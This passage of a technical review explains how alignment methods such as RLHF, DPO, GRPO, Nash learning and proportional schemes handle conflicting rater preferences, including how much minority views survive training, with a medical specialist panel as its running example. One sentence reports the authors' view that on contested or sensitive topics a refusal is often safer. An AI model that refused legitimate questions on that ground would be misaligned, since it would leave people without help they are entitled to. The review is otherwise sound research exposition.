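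Letting a language model judge set the weights doesn't avoid the choice. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked these judges to score travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They rewrote each plan in 55 ways that kept its content, such as discussing the travellers in a different order. In a test where one judge reported its weights, the weights changed with the wording. For groups of eight, this moved a plan's score by an average of 14 percent of the typical spread between versions, and by 38 percent or more in the worst 5 percent of cases. Zheng and colleagues used a weighted sum and fixed the weights before the judge saw any candidate answer. Nash welfare needs the same precaution, so w_g should stay fixed during training, although the divisor U_g should change.

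## Methods that set the share of answers each view receives

Nash welfare gives each view a share of responses equal to its weight, but only when no group values the other groups' answers. Other methods target the shares directly. If the target is 80 percent reply A and 20 percent reply B, a policy that always gives reply A misses the target, however highly A scores.

### Imitating the specialists' own answers

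The simplest of these methods uses no scores. Developers ask each of the ten specialists to write the reply they would give, then train the language model to imitate the collection. Eight specialists write A and two write B. Maximum-likelihood training, the standard way to learn from demonstrations, minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the collected replies. If P(y) is reply y's share of the collection, that average is

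−Σ P(y) · log π(y | x) = −Σ P(y) · log P(y) + KL(P ‖ π)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the policy's shares equal the collection's. The best policy therefore sends A to 80 percent of patients and B to 20 percent. This also holds for long replies, because a policy that matches how often each token follows the text before it also matches the shares of whole replies. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small language model this way on American opinion polls, and its answers moved closer to the public's, even on questions it had not seen.

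The logarithm prevents the collapse that expected reward causes, because the loss grows without limit as B's share approaches zero. The loss is 0.50 for the 80/20 split, 0.69 for an even split, and 0.93 if A's share reaches 99 percent.

The resulting policy behaves as if it picked one specialist at random for each patient and sent that specialist's favourite reply. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship. It is hard to manipulate because a specialist gains nothing by exaggerating. The hostile eleventh rater who could dictate the answer under max-min would control only one reply in eleven.

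However, the policy copies each view's share of the demonstrations, which may differ from its share of the specialists. If each minority specialist writes ten replies and each majority specialist writes five, B's share rises to a third. Specialists also demonstrate only their favourite replies. None of them ranks the compromise reply C first, so C never appears in the demonstrations, and the policy can't learn from them that all ten specialists would accept it.

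### An entropy term in place of the starting model

Most developers have comparisons rather than demonstrations from every rater. Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make reward-based training reproduce the shares that a Bradley–Terry reward model implies, a property they call preference matching. The penalty is a function R of a response's own probability, added to the response's reward.

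1. For one prompt, the objective is Σ π_i · (r_i + R(π_i)), where r_i is the reward of response i and π_i its probability.
2. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. So r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) has the same value for every response.
3. The target is π_i = exp(r_i) / Σ exp(r_j), which means that r_i equals log π_i plus a constant.
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant. The left side is the derivative of π · R(π).
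5. Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The last two terms add only constants to the objective, so they don't affect the best policy.

The objective is therefore the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which is the average of −log π and is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. If A wins 80 percent of comparisons with B, A's reward exceeds B's by log 4, and the policy that maximizes the objective produces A four times as often as B.

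The usual KL penalty contains the same entropy term, multiplied by β, and a second term that favours answers the starting model already tends to write. Preference matching fixes β at 1 and drops the second term. In the earlier example, where the starting model wrote B nine times as often as A, A gets 31 percent of answers with the KL penalty and its full 80 percent with preference matching.

Preference matching reproduces the reward model's shares, which match the raters' shares only in simple cases. With all three replies, the fitted rewards were about 0.97 for A, 0 for C and −0.97 for B. Preference matching turns these into shares of 66 percent for A, 25 percent for C and 9 percent for B, although two specialists in ten favour B and none favours C.

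Entropy is also calculated over wordings rather than views. Suppose the model can phrase A in three equally good ways and B in one. Each phrasing of A is four times as likely as B, so A's total share is 12/13, or about 92 percent.

The number of possible texts causes a worse problem in practice. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models that Xiao and colleagues trained, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,272, and nearly all combinations of tokens are nonsense. The entropy term rewards spreading probability over these combinations, so the trained model produced unreadable text, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF.

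Their remedy applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the starting model is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. They prove that the shares still match among the responses above the threshold. To test this, they sampled pairs of responses and measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1.

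| Training | Distance from the reward model's shares | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 |

On OPT-1.3B, the distance fell from 1.16 to 0.68. These are clear improvements, but the match is still poor. A policy that always chose B when the reward model gave it 20 percent would score 1.61, about the same as the best result for Llama-2-7B. Responses more than doubled in length, probably because longer texts have lower probabilities and −log π rewards low probability. Since the reward model set the target, the experiment doesn't show whether the policy's shares came closer to those of human raters.

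### Nash learning mixes only when majorities conflict

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies and uses no reward score. Both policies reply to the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers one reply to the other. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats, and the policy is usually trained by playing against versions of itself.

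Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that without a KL penalty this policy is a maximal lottery, a rule that voting theorists have studied since the 1960s. A maximal lottery is a set of shares such that, at least half the time, raters prefer a reply drawn from it to a reply drawn from any other set of shares. The proof assumes that indifferent raters choose at random.

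The policy mixes replies when majorities form a cycle. Suppose four specialists on another panel rank the replies A, C, B, three rank them C, B, A, and three rank them B, A, C. Then A beats C by seven votes to three, C beats B by seven to three, and B beats A by six to four. If the policy always sent the same reply, a majority would prefer a different one. Under the maximal lottery, the policy sends A and B 40 percent of the time each and C 20 percent.

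Even here the shares aren't proportional to the number of specialists who favour each reply. B and C are each the favourite of three specialists, but C gets the smallest share. In a three-way cycle, a reply's share depends on the margin between the other two, and B beats A only narrowly.

A reply that beats every other by a majority is called a Condorcet winner, and Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that the maximal lottery always sends it. In the specialists' original case the Condorcet winner is A, so Nash learning gives the two dissenters' views no share of the answers. This would still be true if the majority scored A at 8, even though C would then have the highest mean score. Adding a KL penalty gives the other replies some share. With equal starting probabilities and only A and B available, the odds for A are exp(0.3/β), so A is sent 57 percent of the time at β = 1 and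 95 percent at β = 0.1.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these predictions by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated populations. In one population, two in five people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and the other three ranked them blue, red, green. PPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model almost always chose red, which has the highest Borda count. A self-play method from the Nash learning family almost always chose blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green, PPO switched to blue, although people's preferences between red and blue had not changed. In a population with an evenly balanced cycle of preferences, the self-play policy named each colour about a third of the time, while PPO settled arbitrarily on one.

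Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard following a clear majority as a virtue. It stops an irrelevant option from changing the answer, but it gives a minority of two in five no share of the answers.

### Shares in proportion to the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a condition called population-proportional alignment that rules this out. It concerns the ratio of the probability that the policy sends a reply to the share of raters who rank that reply first. For every reply that at least one rater ranks first, this ratio must be at least some positive number α. A ratio of 1 for every such reply means exact proportionality.

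Neither RLHF nor Nash learning meets the condition, even with two answers. Suppose 51 percent of raters prefer A to B. Without a KL penalty, RLHF always sends A, as shown earlier. Under Nash learning, a policy that sends A with probability a wins against one that always sends A with probability 0.5a + 0.49(1 − a), counting a tie as half a win. This is below one half unless a = 1, so always sending A is the only policy that no rival beats. B's ratio is therefore zero under both methods, despite its 49 percent support. If two percent of raters changed sides, both policies would switch to sending only B.

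Random dictatorship is exactly proportional, but Kim and colleagues prove that no method can carry it out from pooled comparisons alone. Their counterexample, with the replies relabelled to fit the specialists' case, uses two panels:

| Ranking | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C, A, B | 1/3 | none |
| B, A, C | 1/3 | none |
| B, C, A | none | 1/3 |

In both panels, A beats C, A beats B and C beats B, each by two votes to one. Any method that uses only these results must produce the same policy for both panels. But a third of the first panel favours the compromise C, and nobody in the second panel does, so exact proportionality requires a different policy for each.

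Comparisons set an upper limit on the share of raters who rank a reply first. Those raters choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the reply's lowest win rate against any other reply. Kim and colleagues' algorithm calculates this limit, u, for every reply and chooses each reply with probability proportional to u.

For the ten specialists, u is 80 percent for A and 20 percent for both B and C. These add up to 120 percent, so the policy sends A to 67 percent of patients and each of the others to 17 percent. C gets a share because the comparisons are consistent with two specialists ranking it first. Every reply gets at least 1/1.2, or 83 percent, of its proportional share, and developers can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons. With only A and B, the split is exactly 80/20. The guarantee is weak in the worst case, because with M replies no method based on comparisons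 can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share for every panel.

The algorithm also limits what a group can gain by misreporting. If the two dissenters falsely ranked C last, C's limit would fall to zero and B's share would rise from 17 to 20 percent. They couldn't raise it further, because B's limit is 20 percent whatever they report about A and C.

A policy with proportional shares cannot always send the Condorcet winner, as the 51 percent case shows. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares towards the reply with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists.

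They tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. One language task used 1,000 simulated people's preferences among ten colours. In the other two, GPT-4.1 played two groups of raters, 80 and 20 percent of the total, that differed in the expertise or style they wanted. The win rates below are against random choice for films and against the untrained model for the language tasks.

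| Task | Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio of share to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Films | Proportional | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Colours | Proportional | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| Expertise | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Expertise | Proportional | 0.761 | 0.143 |
| Style | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |
| Style | Proportional | 0.840 | 0.501 |

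The film results support the theory. Every film with any support kept at least 49 percent of its proportional share, but people liked the policy's choices less often on average. A group that misreported its preferences gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but less than 0.1 under the proportional method at one intermediate setting.

The results on open-ended text are much weaker. With two opposed groups, the ratio should in theory be 1, but the trained model reached only 0.143 on expertise. If the smaller group was the one that fell short, it received about 3 percent of the responses instead of 20 percent, hardly more than under DPO. Kim and colleagues note that using GPT-4.1 to classify each response adds noise to the measurement, and they call the findings initial evidence that the method scales.

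### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach keeps conflicting views in separate reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) fits an ensemble of weighted reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that score one response above the other equals the share of raters who prefer it. Two functions are enough for the specialists. One ranks the replies as the majority does and has a weight of 0.8, and the other ranks them as the minority does and has a weight of 0.2.

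Developers then train a separate policy on each function. Each policy can concentrate on the response its function scores highest without eliminating the other policies' responses, because developers apply the weights after training. Sampling the two specialists' policies in proportion to their weights gives the 80/20 split.

The ensemble can stay small however many raters there are. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble whose size is proportional to 1/ε can keep the average squared gap between its shares and the raters' below ε. To see why, suppose developers could draw k raters at random and use their preferences as the ensemble. Its share for any pair of answers would have a variance of at most 1/(4k). With 25 raters, that is 0.01, so the ensemble's share would typically be within about 10 percentage points of the share among all raters.

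Finding the reward functions is harder because developers see only pooled votes. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. In practice, they fit one reward model to the vote shares, then fit the next to the remaining errors, recalculate the weights and repeat.

They tested this on four datasets with several annotators per comparison, though in one dataset the annotators were models. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that only picks a winner for each pair. Gains tapered off at around six models. This is a weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model outputs probabilities and can also predict a 60/40 vote. The ensemble's real advantage should appear in trained policies, but the experiments only used the reward models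 to rank sampled responses. The rankings differed between models, so the models had not all learned the same view.

Calibration on pairs doesn't determine what share of raters favours each answer, for the same reason that exact proportionality can't be achieved. Three functions, one ranking A highest (weight 0.6), one C (0.2) and one B (0.2), can fit the ten specialists' comparisons just as well as the two functions above. Sampling their policies would give C to a fifth of patients.

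Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward functions that disagree with raters far more than necessary, with limited loss of calibration. This could protect users from extreme views, but it could also remove a legitimate minority view. On the choice between A and B, the minority's function disagrees with 80 percent of specialists and the majority's with 20 percent, so a cut-off at three times the lowest possible disagreement, or 60 percent, would remove the minority's function. However, the disagreement score is an average over all prompts, so the method should keep the function of a school that differs from other specialists on only a few questions.

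### Letting the user name a school of thought

A conditioned policy takes the desired viewpoint as part of the prompt. Developers label each judgment with the specialist's school, add a school's name to each training prompt, and score the response with that school's reward model. As in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, the groups then no longer compete over the answer. Ordinary expected-reward training works well because specialists within a school agree, and each school gives the answers to its own prompts a score of 10.

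The method depends on labels that developers often lack. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one partial remedy, a framework called PAL that learns reward functions for subgroups. It adapts ideal-point models from political science, which place people in a low-dimensional space according to their choices. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists other techniques that adapt a model to a group or user from very little information.

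Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular school of thought is less reliable. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that a model prompted to answer as a demographic group can fail to reflect that group's observed preferences. Developers can check for these problems by comparing the model's answers with new judgments from specialists in that school.

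A conditioned policy could serve a doctor whose hospital follows one school's protocol, or who wants to hear the case for the other. Most patients can't name a school, so the policy needs a default for them. If it picks a school at random in proportion to each school's membership, it reproduces the 80/20 split.

### Patients who get the answer most specialists reject

Under an 80/20 split, one patient in five receives reply B, which eight of the ten specialists score at 2. These patients receive it by chance, not because of anything about their health. When two patients ask the same question, or one patient asks it twice, the two recommendations differ 32 percent of the time.

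Randomising is also a poor way to find the right answer. Suppose one treatment is right for everyone, and the majority picked it with probability q. Always answering A, the majority's choice, is right with probability q, while answering A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time is right with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). If q = 0.8, these probabilities are 80 and 68 percent. The split is right more often than always answering A only if q is below 0.5, and then always answering B would be better still.

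The best argument for the split is that it limits how many patients a mistake reaches. If treatment X turns out to be harmful, a policy that always sends A will have recommended it to every patient, while the split will not have recommended it to a fifth of them. Doctors could also discover the harm sooner by comparing how the two groups fared. But that would be a medical experiment, which needs the patients' consent and a record of what happened to them.

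Randomising is easier to defend when variety is valuable in itself. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling from the ensemble's policies for stories, images and recommendations. For open-ended advice, they would show the user several responses or merge them into one. On highly contested or sensitive topics, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. Randomising also suits the simulated surveys Jo has in mind, where researchers want the distribution of answers and nobody acts on a single one.

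A merged answer for the ten specialists would be a more exact version of reply C. It could state that eight of ten recommend X and two recommend Y, give each side's reasons, and explain when each treatment applies. Every patient would then learn how opinion divides, so none would unknowingly receive the minority's recommendation. Stating the count also reduces the risk of false balance. However, the reply is longer, leaves a difficult choice to the patient and their doctor, and doesn't help a user who needs one immediate instruction.

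### Data that would let training find such a reply

None of the methods in this section reliably finds reply C, even though all ten specialists score it 7. The table shows the shares each method gives in the original case, without a KL penalty.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating favourite replies | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Preference matching | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
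| Population-proportional | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Calibrated ensemble, two functions | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Calibrated ensemble, three functions | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Where C does get a share, the method does so without measuring whether everyone accepts it. The ten specialists all rank C second, but comparisons show only that it loses to A and beats B. Asking each specialist for the best of three replies would make C look worse, because nobody would pick it. Halpern and colleagues suggest collecting richer judgments such as full rankings. Rankings can't show whether a second choice is nearly as good as the first or barely tolerable, but scores or a simple mark of "acceptable" can.

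Raters also have to see a reply before they can approve of it. If the starting model rarely reports disagreements, developers can ask specialists to write replies that do, or have a language model combine the answers from an ensemble of policies. Imitation training can then teach the model this kind of reply directly, because the specialists are now asked to "write what a patient should know about your profession's views" instead of "write what you would recommend".

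Changing what raters are asked may help most. Specialists who disagree about treatment can still agree on whether a reply describes both positions accurately. If they score replies on that basis, both groups should score C higher. C's mean needs to exceed only 8.2, A's original score, for ordinary expected-reward training to choose it.

To train a model to state the share accurately in its reply, developers would have to record how the specialists voted on each training prompt. They would then penalise the squared difference between the stated share and each specialist's vote, counted as 1 for X and 0 for Y. The average penalty is lowest when the stated share matches the true one, here 80 percent. For new prompts, a model trained to imitate specialists could estimate the share. With only ten votes, sampling error alone is about 13 percentage points, so "eight of the ten specialists asked"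 is more accurate than "80 percent of specialists".

Developers can't tell from votes alone whether the two dissenters have made a mistake or noticed a danger. To find out, they need the dissenters' reasons and the majority's response, which the radiology panels in the first section produced by discussing their disagreements. If the majority accepts a warning about X after hearing the reasons, the right reply to train on gives every patient the warning.

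## What trained models keep of minority judgments

The derivations so far describe the best possible policy under each objective. Training usually doesn't reach that policy, so only experiments can show how much of a minority's judgment survives. The most detailed evidence comes from opinion surveys rather than from experts.

### Eleven mixtures and five training paths

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on controlled mixtures of two groups' opinions. The questions came from OpinionQA, a collection of American multiple-choice survey questions that records how different groups answered. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most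 common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for the party comparison, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

Half of the questions were used for training, each in 25 wordings, and the other half tested whether the effects carried over to new questions. Each group's most common answer represented the whole group, so minority answers within the group were lost before training began.

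For each pair, the researchers built eleven training sets, in which the first group's answer supplied from 0 to 100 percent of the examples, in steps of 10. They trained three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) along five paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training by imitation. One path stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Every stage before the last used an even mixture, so the proportions varied only in the last stage.

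The agreement score is the percentage of questions on which the model's most likely answer matches the first group, counting only questions on which it matches one of the two groups. Amplification is how much further this score is from 50 percent than the first group's share of the training examples is. If 80 percent of the examples come from Democrats and the model matches them on 90 percent of the counted questions, amplification is 10 points. A model that always matched the larger group would average 25 points over the eight uneven mixtures that included both groups.

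Averaged over the five paths, amplification on the questions covered in training ranged from 5.5 to 14.2 points across the nine combinations of model and pair of groups. The training path made more difference than the model or the groups:

| Training path | Average amplification | Range over nine combinations | Confidence at an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | below 0.25 |
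| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | above 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | nearly 0.8 |

Confidence is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it gives one option all the probability. Only Qwen on education had a negative amplification score.

When 60 percent of the final-stage examples were Democratic, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 72 percent after SFT, 75 percent after SFT and DPO, and 70 percent after SFT and GRPO. With DPO followed by GRPO, agreement reached 74 percent only when 80 percent of the examples were Democratic.

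On questions that training had not covered, agreement also moved towards the larger group, but usually by less than the mixture did. Amplification was negative in 43 of the 45 combinations of path, model and groups. The pattern on covered questions held when Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated the party runs with new random seeds and when they added up to five times as many general-knowledge examples to SFT.

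### Scoring only the top answer

The agreement score counts only a policy's most likely answer, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the SFT result and the earlier proof that imitation reproduces the shares in its training data. A policy that gives the majority answer 80 percent of the time and the minority answer 20 percent has copied an 80/20 mixture perfectly. But its most likely answer is always the majority's, so its agreement score is 100 percent and its amplification is 20 points.

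A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the researchers assigned a 60/40 mixture at random across the 25 wordings of each question, the first group's answer would be in the majority for about 85 percent of the questions. A perfect imitator would score about 85 percent, well above the 72 percent that Llama reached. Llama's low confidence after SFT also suggests that both answers kept a substantial probability.

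Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full distributions. They measured how far the model's probabilities were from each group's survey responses and scored which group was closer. Amplification fell on all five paths, with the largest drop after SFT, but remained positive on average.

Faithful copying can also look like amplification on this second score. Suppose one group splits 60/40 on a two-option question and the other 40/60. A policy that copies an 80/20 training mixture is 0.2 from the first group and 0.4 from the second. The groups are only 0.2 apart, so the score places the policy entirely on the first group's side. Many of the party questions had similar splits in the two groups. A more direct test would compare the probability of the larger group's answer with its share of the training examples.

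The top answer is still the right thing to measure if developers always have the model output its most likely response, because a policy with an 80/20 split between replies A and B then sends A to every patient. A proportional policy gives the minority its share of replies only if the model samples responses according to their probabilities.

Models trained with DPO followed by GRPO, the path with the least amplification, still had confidence above 0.85 at every mixture. On a two-option question, a confidence of 0.9 means one answer has a probability of about 99 percent. The trained models therefore gave one group's answer on some questions and the other group's on the rest, but nearly always gave the same answer to any one question. A medical model like this might recommend the minority's treatment for some conditions and the majority's for others, but nearly all patients with the same condition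 would hear the same recommendation.

### Why GRPO amplified least

In theory, a model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty should eventually give the majority's answer every time. Liu, Xu and colleagues used no KL penalty, yet the two training paths that ended in GRPO amplified the majority's answer least. The way they rewarded answers explains most of this discrepancy.

Suppose a question has two options. Training rewards the majority's answer with probability p, and the policy gives that answer with probability q.

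1. GRPO samples eight answers and draws one target for all of them. The target is the majority's answer with probability p. Answers that match the target earn 1 and the others earn 0.
2. Suppose the target is the majority's answer. In a large group of samples, the average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The advantage is therefore (1 − q)/√(q(1 − q)) for the majority's answer and −q/√(q(1 − q)) for the minority's.
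3. The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the answer's effect on the log-odds of the majority's answer, which is 1 − q for the majority's answer and −q for the other. Averaging over the two answers gives a push of √(q(1 − q)) towards the majority.
4. If the target is the minority's answer, the push has the same size and the opposite sign.
5. The expected push is therefore p · √(q(1 − q)) − (1 − p) · √(q(1 − q)), or

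(2p − 1) · √(q(1 − q))

When the share of raters who prefer an answer, p, is above one half, training pushes the policy towards that answer, whatever the policy's current probability q of giving it. The push weakens as q rises past p but doesn't change direction, so the policy doesn't settle at the raters' own split. The table uses p = 0.8.

| Policy's share for the majority's answer | Expected push | Chance that all eight samples agree |
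|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 92% |

If all eight samples agree, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers even more likely. At that temperature, a policy that otherwise gives the majority's answer 90 percent of the time would produce it in 96 percent of samples, and all eight would agree 71 percent of the time.

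GRPO therefore amplified the majority less because its updates faded, not because its objective favors a proportional split. With longer training, the policy should keep moving slowly towards the majority. Chance may also have helped some minority answers. If a question draws several minority targets early, the policy can move towards the minority's answer until all the samples agree, and then the updates stop.

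Liu, Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the order of training matters. DPO leaves the model confident, so a later GRPO stage, which unlike DPO depends on fresh samples, has little variety to learn from. At their setting of β = 0.1, DPO's ideal policy multiplies the starting odds by (p/(1 − p))^10, which greatly magnifies a majority, as shown earlier.

### Restoring a balance that training has lost

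The same formulas help explain which methods can undo an existing preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues started with eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent after SFT. They trained each version further along the five paths and varied the mixture in the last stage.

A second round of SFT brought every version back to equal agreement, at a final mixture between 40 and 60 percent. SFT moves a model toward the mixture in the current training data, wherever the model starts.

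DPO on an even mixture left the models close to where they began. In the formula, p/(1 − p) equals 1 when p is one half, so the ideal policy keeps the starting odds. Under the same formula, odds of 99 to 1 return to even when about 61 percent of the comparisons favour the other side. The most one-sided models in the experiment also needed a clear majority of opposing examples.

GRPO's expected push is likewise zero on an even mixture. It has a further problem with one-sided models, because it can reward only the answers that the model samples. If the opposing answer almost never appears, even a training set that rewards nothing else has little effect. When a path combined DPO and GRPO, some models never reached equality at any mixture:

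| Model | DPO then GRPO | GRPO then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 11 failed | 3 of 11 failed |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 of 11 failed | 7 of 11 failed |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 of 11 failed | none failed |

With SFT followed by only one of the two methods, at most two of the eleven versions of each model failed.

If a medical model already favours treatment X, training it with DPO or GRPO on equal numbers of comparisons favouring X and Y will not make it more balanced. SFT on equal numbers of replies recommending each treatment probably would. But SFT also strongly amplified imbalances in the top-answer score, so the mixture would have to be close to even.

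Later training can also hide an earlier preference without erasing it. When the last stages reversed Llama's original preference, halving the final update brought back the opposing group's answer on 21 to 59 percent of the questions the model had answered in line with its new preference. When the last stages kept the original preference, the figure was 6 percent or less. Halving an update undoes part of its effect, so this is only modest evidence of a hidden preference.

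### Reasoning and the order of the options

The researchers also trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The agreement score then rose almost in step with the mixture, so most of the amplification disappeared. However, once the models had written their reasoning, they assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. Any variety would have to come from different chains of reasoning, and the test generated only the most likely chain for each question. The test therefore doesn't measure what share of users would receive the minority's answer in ordinary use.

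Reversing the order of the options in most cases reversed the direction in which agreement changed with the mixture. Many of the questions offer a scale, such as from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the models seem to have partly learned which option numbers to choose. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect, especially after DPO or GRPO. The experiment is good evidence about how training treats unequal shares of answers, but weaker evidence that the models adopted either group's values.

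### Whose ratings, and how developers combine them

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used ratings of longer responses instead of survey answers. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their scores differed in 85 percent of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

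The choice of raters had small but consistent effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. Raters within each group also disagreed, with agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

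The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered more:

| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement improves safety. But averaging the ratings removes the disagreement, and it did about as well as keeping every rating. The benefit over majority voting therefore seems to come from retaining the strength of people's judgments, much as two strong objections can lower reply A's mean score even when they are outvoted. The poor result for full agreement may also reflect a lack of data, because raters agreed on only about 15 percent of the responses.

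The rating scale had a similar but smaller effect. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198.

DPO also changed the models far more than GRPO did. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. In the survey experiment, too, GRPO often changed the model less.

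These scores don't show whether a minority's view survived. Lower toxicity may mean that the policy avoids responses that a few raters strongly objected to, which would preserve their judgment in one sense. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask those raters to judge the new responses. They also tested every model at a temperature of zero, so they couldn't measure how often each view would appear in a model's responses.

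### Acceptable answers that labels discard

The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues concerns the stage before training, when developers turn people's judgments into a training target. The researchers compared the full set of acceptable responses to each prompt with the single most accepted one, but did not train a model.

| Response position | Prompts where it was the single winner | Prompts where at least two of three people accepted it | Acceptances lost by keeping only winners |
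|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 30% |
| B | 36 | 80 | 55% |
| C | 14 | 73 | 80% |

A single label can discard a lot of information. Choosing one winner makes position A look far more popular than position C, although almost as many prompts had an acceptable response in C as in A.

The order of the responses may account for most of A's lead, so the lead doesn't show that A won because of a dominant viewpoint. With only three people per prompt, ties are common. If participants had accepted responses at random at the study's overall rate, and every tie had gone to the response listed first, A, B and C would have won about 56, 31 and 19 prompts, which is similar to the observed pattern.

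### How much experts disagree

Experts' judgments are harder to interpret than those of survey respondents, who can disagree without anyone being wrong. How much experts disagree depends on what they are judging.

HealthBench's criteria are worth between −10 and +10 points, but the physicians' grades described earlier record only whether a response met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 combinations of prompt, response and criterion. Two people grading at random would have disagreed about 35 percent of the time if each judged the criterion met 77 percent of the time, as the physicians did.

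HealthBench cannot show how training treats a minority, because 94 percent of its cases have exactly two graders and most disagreements are therefore one against one. A few unusual physicians do not explain the disagreement, since removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used a larger panel of ten physicians, who judged five language models' answers to each of 200 examination-style questions. On average, pairs of physicians agreed on the correctness of 84 percent of answers. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.61. Each physician disagreed with the majority of the other nine on about 12 percent of answers. The physicians agreed much less about the questions' difficulty, with an alpha of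 0.21.

For another 3,600 questions, two physicians judged each answer, and a tenth physician voted when they reached no majority. The two reached no majority on 2,770 of the 18,000 answers, and the extra vote settled 2,537 of them, so one person's judgment determined about one label in seven. In 120 other cases, the extra vote created a tie, which could happen only if one of the first two physicians had abstained. Those labels had therefore rested on a single opinion.

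The median abstention rate among physicians rose from 2.7 percent on the questions they considered easiest to 13.7 percent on those they considered hardest. Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out of the vote, so a training set built from these labels would not record that some experts felt unable to judge.

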